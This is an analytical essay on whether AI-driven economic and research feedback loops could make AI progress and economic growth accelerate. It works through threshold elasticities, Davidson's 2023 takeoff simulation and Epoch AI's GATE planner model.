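AI would produce an acceleration here if it helped both researchers and the wider economy, but not if it helped only one of them. So if the research loop is already close to the threshold, an economic effect too weak to matter by itself can determine whether an acceleration happens.

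### How much output one point of capability must add

How strong would the economy's response have to be for the training-compute loop to sustain itself with no help from better algorithms? Let each year's addition to training compute be proportional to output. Output depends on capability, and capability depends on training compute:

dT/dt ∝ Y, Y ∝ C^ε(Y,C), C ∝ T^ε(C,T)

Substituting each into the one before it gives

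dT/dt ∝ T^(ε(Y,C) × ε(C,T))

Dividing by T gives the growth rate of training compute, which rises as T rises only if ε(Y,C) × ε(C,T) is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. The paper defines C as the exponential of the ECI, so the elasticity ε(C,T) is about 6.5. The choice of scale doesn't affect the strength of the loop, because a different scale would change ε(C,T) and ε(Y,C) by offsetting factors.

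The threshold for ε(Y,C) is then 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise output by about 15 percent, or nearer 17 percent with compounding over the whole point. One point is a small step, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Cunningham and colleagues' data. Ten times the compute adds 15 points, and those 15 points must make the economy ten times larger to keep the loop going.

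Cunningham and colleagues also publish a 15 percent threshold, but theirs is the amount by which one more ECI point must raise the productivity of AI research. The threshold for output, which isn't in their paper, comes from putting their estimate of 6.5 into their condition and leaving out every feedback loop except the one through training compute. The estimate is probably more reliable for the output threshold than for the research one, because it comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. To apply it to algorithms, they have to assume that an algorithmic improvement works equally well at every scale, and they cite evidence that it doesn't.

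The whole economy is far below the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, reaching the threshold of 15 percent per point would require output to grow more than eightfold every year. Even on the very generous assumption that AI caused all of a 3 percent annual rise in US output, each point would have added only 0.2 percent, and the loop would have a strength of about 0.014. A loop that weak adds 1.4 percent to the growth in compute from other causes, so growth of 100 percent a year would become roughly 102 percent. AI's measured effects on output are smaller than the 3 percent assumed here.

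The economic loops need less strength if the research loop supplies some of it. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8, and get 9 percent per point. They think the survey figure is very likely too high, and even 9 percent is below their threshold of 15. A gain of 9 percent per point implies a research loop with a strength of about 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for the economic loops to supply.

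Output would then have to rise by about 7 percent per ECI point if the extra money bought only training compute. If it also paid for research compute, and compute made up two-thirds of research costs, about 4 percent would be enough. (The two-thirds comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model.) At the current pace of 14 points a year, the economy would still have to grow by roughly 75 percent a year to achieve 4 percent per point.

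The elasticities will probably change, and these figures would change with them. A point of ECI may be worth much more to the economy once AI can complete whole jobs than it is today. An acceleration could also begin and then stop if AI quickly improved the algorithms it was good at improving but left the rest as they were.

Passing the threshold doesn't make growth fast, either. A single loop with a strength of 1.05 that started from 3 percent growth would mathematically take more than 650 years to reach infinity. By the time compute had increased tenfold, growth would be only 12 percent faster, or about 3.4 percent a year. With a strength of 1.5, reaching infinity would take a little under 70 years.

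### One company's revenue as output

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, Y can also be the revenue of a single AI company. The one-for-one assumption suits a company better than a whole economy, because one buyer can often order more chips without raising their price much, while the whole world cannot.

The loop looks far stronger on this reading. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI timelines, reported in August 2026 that the leading AI company's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Since tenfold growth in compute also adds about 15 points, the loop's implied strength is almost exactly 1. Neither group makes this comparison, which only combines their published numbers.

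The tenfold figure does not show that AI companies have reached self-sustaining acceleration, because it is a trend over time. The condition depends on how much revenue one more point of capability would bring in with everything else unchanged. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, while the ECI is now rising by about 15 points a year. Dividing one trend by the other gives "tenfold per 15 points" regardless of what made the revenue grow. The AI Futures Project names two other drivers, the share of compute that companies use to serve customers and the profit margin on that service. If capability explains only half of the growth in revenue, measured on a logarithmic scale, the strength falls to 0.5.

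The company takes some of its revenue from other firms, including rival AI developers whose customers switch. This strengthens the company's feedback loop for a time, but the elasticity must fall as fewer customers are left to win.

The estimate also depends on the company and the period. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth at the leading company to slow, and estimates the current rate at 5- to 7-fold a year. With the ECI growing by 15 points a year, that rate gives a strength between 0.70 and 0.84. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year for AI companies other than Anthropic, and that rate gives a strength of about 0.48.

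Finally, a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without growth in outside inputs, and these have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading developers have doubled or tripled each year, and investors have supplied much of the money. Even with these growing inputs, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, as one would expect if the loops were below the threshold. Two years of data show no sign of acceleration, though they can't exclude a slow one.

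Investors' money could be part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating Y as a developer's whole budget, so that ε(Y,C) measures how much extra funding a better model attracts from customers or investors. They list how financing costs respond to new capabilities among the data they would most like to have.

### An economy with several kinds of research

The general mathematics behind the condition comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Its model starts from a standard growth theory in which ideas become harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research effort. The model divides research into sectors, such as software and chip design, and connects them in an "innovation network", in which progress in one sector makes research in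 others more productive. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments.

AI changes this economy by taking over tasks that people used to do. A country can't easily double its workforce by investing more, but it can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them. Those workers produce goods, do research, and help design the next chips. Davidson and colleagues divide the resulting feedback into a technological loop, in which the research sectors improve one another, and an economic loop, in which higher output finances further research. If the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas, growth becomes explosive, which they define as a growth rate that keeps rising rather than one above a particular threshold, such as 30 percent a year.

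*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, restates the condition in terms of money, requiring that every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output. Whether this holds depends on the share of income that goes to labor, how fast returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Given past estimates of returns to research, AI would have to take over only 13 percent of tasks to meet the condition if it advanced equally in every sector.

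That number is surprisingly low, and growth rises steeply on the way to it. According to Davidson and colleagues, 8 percent is enough to double long-run growth. This is the same amplification as before. A loop at half the required strength doubles the effect of an outside push, and the amplification grows without limit as the loop nears the threshold.

Their simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. Output then reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give an infinite value. Nobody expects infinite output in a real economy, so the result means that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

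Probably little of this comes directly from the economic loop. If wages are about 60 percent of income and AI does 5 percent of tasks, the elasticity of output of goods and services with respect to AI workers is roughly 0.03. Ten times as many AI workers would then raise output by only 7 percent, before counting any improvement in technology. Davidson and colleagues also find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly for chips than elsewhere. So research probably accounts for most of the effect in the simulation. Output still matters because it pays for the chips that AI workers run on, and even a small contribution can be decisive near the threshold.

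The six-year result therefore gives little support to the idea that economic growth by itself will speed up AI. It applies to an economy in which AI has already taken over software research, and a forecaster trying to predict when that will happen can't assume it already has.

The other weak point is the assumption about how tasks combine. In the simulation and the 13 percent calculation, a 1 percent increase in AI workers' output always raises total output by a fixed percentage, however many AI workers there already are. This rules out bottleneck tasks. If some necessary tasks still need people, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, the elasticity falls, and growth can fade even after it has begun to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because each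 new task gives the growing number of AI workers something useful to do. The outcome then depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent, and their condition doesn't predict that speed.

### Chips that help make more chips

The Forethought note considers a later stage, when AI has taken over all the work of improving AI. It gives separate odds for three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

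| Loops at work | Forethought's probability that progress accelerates |
| --- | --- |
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software efficiency has doubled 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the evidence is consistent with progress either accelerating or not. For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical value of about 5 and cuts it to 3, because human thinking is only part of what goes into chip research. It then doubles the value, because better chips also allow more capable models, and lowers it to about 4, because the easiest improvements come first. Even after a further reduction for approaching physical limits, it expects a value above 1.

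The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives a value of 1. Any improvement in the robots' own technology raises that value. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The strengths of the loops add up, as they do in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, so several loops can accelerate together when none would alone. Forethought puts the chance that the three loops combined are strong enough to accelerate at 90 percent. If the loops were independent, there would already be a 96 percent chance that at least one was strong enough by itself. Forethought's estimate is lower because it expects the loops to be strong or weak together. For instance, all three would be weaker if more intelligence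 turned out to be of little help in research.

Chip production is the closest of these to the economic feedback loop. The 80 percent applies to Forethought's scenario, in which machines do all tasks and output can grow in proportion to the number of machines. The economic loop's present strength is only about 0.014 because people still do most other tasks, so a large increase in computing adds little to output. The 80 percent is therefore almost no help in forecasting the years before full automation. It also leaves out regulation and other human obstacles, and Forethought says the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower.

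### Why the economic loops are slower

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out when they put numbers into their model, both for simplicity and because they expect larger economic loops to be slower, though they don't estimate how much slower. Including them would mean estimating five more elasticities, which they leave to future work. One of these is the response of output to capability, for which they find little direct evidence. Their conclusion that AI is currently below the threshold therefore applies only to research. Adding the economic loops would hardly change that conclusion if the economy's response to AI is as weak as it now appears.

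The economic route will probably take longer than the algorithmic one. A developer can put a better algorithm into its next training run without waiting for anyone else. Before economic gains from AI can fund further AI progress, businesses have to adopt AI and reorganize their work around it, the gains have to become income, and someone has to invest that income in data centers and chips.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one pass its "generation time". The condition for acceleration doesn't depend on generation time, though it does affect how fast AI improves. Suppose a software loop takes three months, an economic loop takes three years, and each pass through the software loop improves AI by 10 percent. In three years, twelve passes through the software loop would improve AI about threefold. The economic loop would have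 to triple AI's capability in a single pass to keep up.

Ord shows that growth can't reach a singularity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. If the generation time stays fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. He also shows that the singularities in models like that of Davidson and colleagues depend partly on the type of equation. In these models, the rate of progress is proportional to a power of the current level of technology, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. A slightly different equation gives extremely fast growth without a singularity.

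Part of Ord's criticism points toward faster progress. He regards Davidson and colleagues' model as something of a lower bound because it counts gains in the efficiency of AI labor but not in its intelligence. But the point about generation time applies especially to the economic loop, since a loop that includes building a chip factory can't go faster than the construction. Software research, by contrast, might shorten its cycle from months to weeks as AI takes over more of it.

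## Tom Davidson's 2023 simulation

Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their numbers, but Davidson's earlier simulation, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), combined the research loop and the economic loop in one model of the world economy. Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of how much computation advanced AI needs, but replaced her steady trends in hardware, algorithms and spending with growth that speeds up as AI takes over more work.

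Davidson asks how long it takes to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He calls this interval "takeoff". A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that relies on the brain. Working out what is wrong with a pipe counts, but the physical labor of fixing it doesn't. Davidson weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms would profit from the change and could adapt their workflows within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace the workers.

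AI that did 20 percent of the world's work would add roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labor. Davidson admits that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring AI to 5 percent, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy.

Both milestones describe what AI could do if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. AI could go from 20 to 100 percent on this measure while output hardly changed, if firms were slow to adopt it. Davidson's model has no such delay, so improved capabilities raise output immediately in his simulation.

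### One time step

Each step of the simulation starts with the effective compute of the largest training run, which is its physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (Davidson calls this efficiency "software"). Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson assumes that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every cognitive task as to do 20 percent of them, and he calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap. His best guesses are 10³⁶ operations for all tasks and 10³² for 20 percent, both using 2020 algorithms.

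The model then calculates what the economy produces. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it uses three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. Their results determine the capital, compute and level of automation at the start of the next step. Labor and general productivity follow paths that AI can't change.

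All three functions have a form that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which extra output on one task can only partly make up for a shortage on another. A simplified version without capital shows how it works. Let L be the number of workers, x the share of tasks that AI does, and C the work that AI does, measured in human workers. People and AI each spread their effort evenly over their own tasks:

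output = [x × (C/x)^ρ + (1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ determines how much the remaining human tasks limit production. If ρ were zero, extra AI work would always raise output by a fixed percentage, as in the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. When ρ is negative, some tasks become bottlenecks, and these become more severe as ρ falls.

Suppose AI does each of its tasks only as well as the workers could after moving to the tasks left for them. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x), because the same workers now cover fewer tasks. If AI work is unlimited, the AI term in the equation disappears (ρ is negative) and the increase is

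1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The Open Philanthropy report on the model uses ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by two to eight, depending on how much AI work there is.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
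| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

When takeoff begins, AI would thus have raised a ceiling tied to output by at most a factor of two. The full model allows less, because neither people nor AI can do the fixed share of tasks it reserves for machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" in the Open Philanthropy report is that unlimited AI labor without additional capital would raise output about sixfold, but progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. The full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the limit for output at about fourfold. Even a sixfold rise in output would cover less than one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap.

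In Davidson's model, AI also speeds up research only on chips and algorithms, not in medicine, energy or other fields. General productivity keeps growing at its old pace, and without AI the economy would grow by about 3 percent a year. Including AI's effect on other research would raise output further and make the economic loop stronger.

### How the model spends the money

The budget for the largest run is a share of world output:

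dollars spent on the run = GWP × share of GWP spent on AI compute × share of that compute used in the run

The training budget's growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of GWP and the two shares. If GWP growth rises from 3 to 7 percent, training budgets grow 4 percentage points faster. The Open Philanthropy report uses continuous growth rates, so this sum is exact.

Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has led to about five doublings of operations per dollar, and each doubling for software research has led to about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The model applies these ratios to future research, including research by AI. If human effort doubles and automation doubles each researcher's output, total research input quadruples.

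Human investment grows faster after what Davidson calls "wake-up", when investors and governments recognize how much AI could be worth. These are the main settings after that point:

| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World spending on AI compute | doubles about every 3 years | about 10% of GWP, implied by the limits below |
| Share of AI compute used in the largest run | two- or threefold a year | about 10% |
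| Cost of the largest run | follows from the rows above | about 1% of GWP |
| Hardware research | 17% a year, up from 4% | 1% of GWP |
| Human labor in software research | 25% a year, up from 20% | a share of GWP |
| Share of compute running AI software researchers | rises quickly | about 20% |

The second row is vague because Davidson's report gives a threefold annual increase but equates it with a continuous growth rate of 72 percent, which is only a doubling each year. The total speeds he reports fit the doubling better.

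Operations per dollar respond slowly to the extra money because they depend on cumulative spending. When growth in annual hardware research spending jumps from 5 to 17 percent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10 percent growth.

The limit on spending for the largest training run, 1 percent, resembles Cotra's ceiling, but it is a share of world output. In Davidson's simulations, AI usually automates everything before a run gets that expensive, so a rising ceiling has little effect. Higher world output matters because it makes any given share worth more dollars, even when spending is far below the ceiling.

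That probably makes the economic loop too strong in the early years, when budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations. If the economy turned out 5 percent larger than expected, it's not obvious that investors would spend 5 percent more on the next training run.

### When investors wake up

One critic and the main text of the Open Philanthropy report both give the wake-up threshold as 6 percent of cognitive tasks, which the main text calls Davidson's "current best-guess value". But a footnote in the report gives it as 3 percent. By Davidson's method of valuing tasks, 6 percent is worth about $3 trillion a year and 3 percent about $1.5 trillion.

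The difference between the two is small in practice. The model's code calculates the compute needed for other shares of tasks from the requirements for 20 and 100 percent. With the default settings, AI that can do 3 percent of tasks needs about 2 × 10³⁰ operations, and AI that can do 6 percent needs about 5 × 10³⁰. At the pace Cotra expected, effective compute would grow from the first amount to the second in about a year.

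The wake-up threshold depends on what AI could do, whether or not output has risen. Davidson expects investment to accelerate either because AI companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money, but he models neither in detail. Wake-up is therefore part of the growth of the spending share rather than the economic loop.

The cost of the largest training runs has already grown about as fast as Davidson expected it to after wake-up, and it did so before AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy. If investors wake up early, more of the growth in the spending share happens before takeoff starts, which leaves less to speed up takeoff.

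### Five years, or three

In a simple version of Davidson's model where nobody puts AI to work, human investment alone crosses the four orders of magnitude in about eight years. Using a larger share of the world's chips for one run quickly covers about one of the four, and the rest take longer. The full model adds more bottlenecks, which lengthen the total to twelve years. Allowing AI to automate research and production shortens that to five.

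The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that Cotra's growth rates would give a takeoff of eleven years at her initial pace, or fifteen once spending had reached her ceiling. Greater human investment therefore makes little difference to the length of takeoff in the full model, and most of the difference comes from automation.

The Open Philanthropy report explains the size of that effect with a toy calculation. Suppose u is the remaining distance to full automation, falling from 1 at no automation to 0. At a constant speed of 1, going from 20 percent automation to full automation takes 0.8 units of time. If automation raises the speed to 1/u, the time is the integral of u from 0 to 0.8, or 0.32. That is 2.5 times faster, close to the simulation's result.

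The three-year figure in Davidson's abstract comes from a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 model runs with randomly drawn settings. Davidson discards draws in which AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research. This lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff to about four years. Many draws also make AI research easier to automate than other work, which brings the median takeoff down to 2.9 years. With the best-guess settings, takeoff lasts five years for a gap of four orders of magnitude, while the three-year median is for a smaller gap.

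Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, a tenth have a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth have one longer than 12.5 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the same kind of analysis. Davidson puts his own median at three years, with a 10 percent chance of more than twenty, and describes these probabilities as "still massively in flux".

The median date for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 in Davidson's version of Cotra's forecast. The gap between the forecasts depends on how much compute full automation needs:

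| Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10³³ | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 |

(The Open Philanthropy report gives the last shift as eight years, although its dates are twelve years apart.) The table understates how much earlier Davidson's forecast is, because his dates are for full automation and Cotra's are for transformative AI, which Davidson thinks needs a tenth as much compute.

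The forecasts differ most where AI is hardest to build. A larger gap means AI can do useful work long before it can do everything, which gives it more time to speed up its own development. So if the final requirement stays the same, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation.

### How much of the speed-up comes from output

AI arrives sooner in Davidson's model than in Cotra's because the spending share is larger, GWP is higher and research is automated. The Open Philanthropy report attributes about two years of the difference to faster growth of the spending share. It attributes about six years to AI that arrives before full automation, but that figure combines the effects of faster research and higher GWP. Other features of the model push the dates later. Letting AI think longer to make up for a smaller training run would bring the dates forward by about five years.

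Neither that report nor the list of analyses in the code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* includes a run that removes AI's effect on GWP but keeps its effect on research. The published analyses change one setting at a time, compare cautious and aggressive settings, or draw all the settings at random. Davidson names seven settings as the most important for takeoff speed, and none of them describes how strongly output responds to AI.

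The simulated path of GWP allows a rough estimate of the economic loop's strength. The Open Philanthropy report gives median doubling times for GWP, software and operations per dollar at several points before full automation. In the table below, the third column is GWP growth beyond the 3 percent that would happen anyway. The fourth adds the growth of software and of operations per dollar, plus 22 percent a year for world spending on compute, which is Davidson's rate without help from AI. The last column is the loop's strength as defined in the previous section, which is extra GWP growth as a share of all growth in effective compute.

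| Years before full automation | GWP doubles in | Extra GWP growth | Growth from everything else | Strength of the economic loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21.1 years | 0.3% | 68% | 0.004 |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 5.3% | 77% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 26% | 138% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 96% | 600% | 0.14 |

The loop stays well below the strength of 1 it would need to sustain itself. At its strongest, it makes effective compute grow about 19 percent faster than it otherwise would. GWP grows explosively in the last two years, but by then software and hardware are improving so quickly that the extra money adds comparatively little.

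Removing the extra GWP growth would lengthen each part of the path by the third column divided by the fourth. Between five and two years before full automation, for example, the ratio rises from about 7 to 19 percent, so removing the growth adds between four and five months. The delay over the whole ten years is about eleven months, assuming the ratio stays constant during the final year. It would be about seven months if the share of chips used in the largest run were still doubling every year, and about thirteen if the spending share had stopped growing.

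| Cause | Effect on the date of full automation |
| --- | --- |
| Larger spending share | about 2 years earlier |
| Higher GWP | about 1 year earlier (estimated here) |
| Automated research | about 5 years earlier (the rest of Davidson's 6) |

The one-year estimate leaves out some indirect effects. A richer economy buys more computers for AI researchers and more equipment for chip laboratories, so part of the growth in the fourth column comes from higher GWP. But Davidson points out that the GWP path is probably too steep, because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it. Each quantity's median was calculated separately, so a row in the table doesn't describe any single simulated future.

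Faster algorithmic progress would reduce GWP's contribution. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every 2.5 years and noted that a faster rate would bring full automation two to five years earlier. If efficiency instead tripled every year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, the loop's strength five years before full automation would be about 0.03 rather than 0.06.

### Objections to the output assumptions

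Because the model has no deployment delays, it treats AI that could do a fifth of all work as if it were already doing that work. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wanted the model to include these delays explicitly. Davidson's definition of "readily" allows a year for adapting workflows, and he partly accounts for such delays by assuming a smaller gap. The reviewer doubted that this could work, because a smaller gap and a deployment delay might both shorten takeoff yet produce very different paths. Growth also can't approach a singularity unless the delay between an invention and its use shrinks toward zero, which resembles Ord's later argument about generation time.

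Davidson accepts in the Open Philanthropy report that deployment delays would postpone the effects of early AI. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers. This is a reasonable defense of his dates, since most of the speed-up comes from research, but it doesn't apply to the economic loop, which needs hospitals, schools and builders to adopt AI too. A narrower version of the loop might still work, since Davidson suggests that AI could raise chip production considerably even if it hardly affected some other parts of the economy.

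The model also assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. If AI takes over trucking, every driver starts other useful work in the same time step, so output gets the full benefit. Asked about this, Davidson agreed that the assumption is wrong when AI takes over whole jobs, and that a realistic delay would slow takeoff. He expected the problem to matter more for the wider economy than for AI research, where AI would probably take over parts of jobs and researchers would carry on with the rest. If he is right, this problem, too, weakens the economic feedback loop more than the research one.

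A deeper difficulty is that new tasks appear as the economy changes. Davidson measures automation against the work people did in 2020, but by the time AI can do all of that, people may be doing work that didn't exist then. He suggests two adjustments. A more negative ρ would make the automated tasks less important, and the compute requirement for full automation could include the new tasks. A critic of the model replied that this requirement would then depend on the date, because more new tasks would appear the longer takeoff lasted. A user would have to forecast much of what the model is supposed to predict before choosing its settings. The critic is right about long takeoffs, but a three-year takeoff would leave much less time for new kinds of work to appear.

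Davidson represents physical work that AI can't do by giving capital a larger share of tasks. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* asked him to mention this choice much earlier in the report. It limits how far cognitive work can raise GWP until the economy builds more machines.

### Objections to the gap and to investment

The same reviewer considered the gap the most important input and thought some of the evidence for it was badly chosen. Davidson had looked at how much extra compute takes a Go program from amateur play to the best in the world, and at how brain size relates to intelligence in people. Each comparison covers a single skill or a single kind of mind. AI may be far better at some jobs than at others, so the distance from the easiest job to the hardest could be much greater. The reviewer argued that these figures were lower bounds and that Davidson shouldn't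 have averaged them. The full *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that they underestimate the gap but still gives them weight, and it settles on four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight possible. A larger gap would make takeoff slower and give the economic loop more time to work.

The gap also affects when investors wake up, in a way that is hard to defend. If someone decides that the last cognitive tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, but leaves the requirement for 20 percent of tasks unchanged, the code stretches out the whole range of difficulty, including the part below 20 percent. The compute needed to automate 6 percent of tasks then falls to about a tenth of its former value, and investors wake up about two and a half years sooner. Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20 percent, they are probably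 close together below it as well. That could be true on average, but someone who learned only about the hardest tasks would have little reason to expect earlier investment.

The reviewer also wanted evidence that the model could predict anything, and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it forecast the following decade. Even a good result would be only moderately reassuring, since Davidson chose many of the settings with those years in mind. A test on later years is more informative, but the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* covers only his inputs for spending, compute prices and algorithms. It provides little evidence about how output responds to AI, because in the model the economy doesn't grow much faster until AI can do a substantial share of all work.

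In the model, spending grows at one rate before wake-up and another after it, whatever AI companies earn. Nobody decides whether an investment is worth making, which is the weakest part of the investment side. Davidson calls his spending assumptions "hacky" in the Open Philanthropy report. When a reader asked about profits, he called their absence a significant weakness and said that takeoff could be slower if AI companies capture little of the value they create. They might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up. He added that Epoch AI was working on a model in which firms choose how much to invest by weighing future profits.

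## Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI released GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the whole world economy and chooses how much to spend on AI, whereas spending in Davidson's simulation follows preset growth rates. Every year the planner divides output between things people enjoy now and investments that will make them richer later. Nothing caps the cost of a training run, so the planner would put a tenth of world output into one run if that made people better off over time.

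Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) used a planner in *GATE* to avoid guessing how AI companies would compete. Their result is therefore the spending that would be worthwhile for the world as a whole, which is a different kind of number from Cotra's 1 percent. Companies that keep only part of the benefit might never spend that much.

### What holds spending back

Output has five uses:

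output = consumption + computing hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital

The planner picks the amounts that maximize

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth (0.25 percent a year), and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5 percent a year). The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, another dollar is worth 37 percent as much once consumption has doubled.

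This limits investment even when AI promises enormous growth. The formula implies that an investment is worth making only if it returns at least

required return = β + η × growth rate of consumption per person

The planner needs a return of about 8 percent when consumption grows by 2 percent a year, but 48.5 percent when it grows by 30 percent, because extra consumption later is worth less if people will soon be several times as rich.

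The cost of expanding quickly is another restraint. Let z be the computing capacity added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. In GATE's adjustment-cost formula, the planner pays

cost per dollar's worth of chips = ((1 + az)^χ − 1) / (χaz)

where a is a timescale in years and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The defaults are a = 2, based partly on how long chip factories take to build, and χ = 4. Erdil and colleagues chose a steeper curve for chips than for ordinary capital because the chip supply chain is so hard to expand. The table applies the formula to their default and to the two ends of the range they allow.

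| Settings | Adding 30% of the stock | Adding 100% | Adding 200% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mildest (a = 1, χ = 3) | $1.33 | $2.33 | $4.33 |
| Default (a = 2, χ = 4) | $2.31 | $10 | $39 |
| Most severe (a = 4, χ = 5) | $8.42 | $156 | $1,476 |

The default looks too steep for recent years. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that pace the formula gives a cost of at least $21 for each dollar's worth of chips. Yet the "normal" price in GATE is roughly what buyers were paying for Nvidia's H100 chip. Developers probably avoided the higher cost because AI was still a small part of the chip industry. An expansion that took a fifth of world output might well be as expensive as the formula implies.

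Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete at 30 percent a year, so the first column of the table only keeps the stock constant.

Physical limits matter much later in the simulation. Usable compute starts at around 10²⁸ operations a year and levels off at 2 × 10³⁸, a ceiling set by how much heat computers can give off. Chips can become at most 100,000 times more efficient than today's, and progress slows as they approach that limit, falling to half speed when they are halfway there in orders of magnitude. Software has a similar limit, set by default at a 10,000-fold improvement.

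### From money to automated tasks

The planner can get more effective compute by buying chips or by paying for research. Research follows the same equation for hardware and software:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by about 10 percent. As before, further improvements get harder to find, here at a rate set by φ. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware designs improve only new chips.

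AI doesn't do research in GATE. Money is the only input to research, so AI speeds it up only by making the world richer. This makes GATE close to a pure model of the economic feedback loop, without the separate research loop. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that GATE can't produce the software explosion some AI researchers expect. In the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy were growing by more than 1,000 percent.

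The planner then divides effective compute between training and running AI:

compute for training + compute for running AI ≤ total effective compute

growth of the largest training run = compute for training

GATE has a single training run, which never stops and keeps accumulating. When budgets grow exponentially, the most recent additions make up most of the total, so this is less strange than it sounds.

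In GATE, running an AI model for longer on a task can make up for some missing training. Using 100 times as much compute to run the model replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. The increase in running compute is capped at 100,000-fold, so the largest training run can match one about 316 times as large.

In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start and all of them at 10^36.5 operations, an estimate based on Cotra's report. With the default settings, the share begins to rise about six orders of magnitude below that level, and each tenfold increase in compute from there automates another 15 percent of tasks. These tasks include physical work, though GATE does not model robots.

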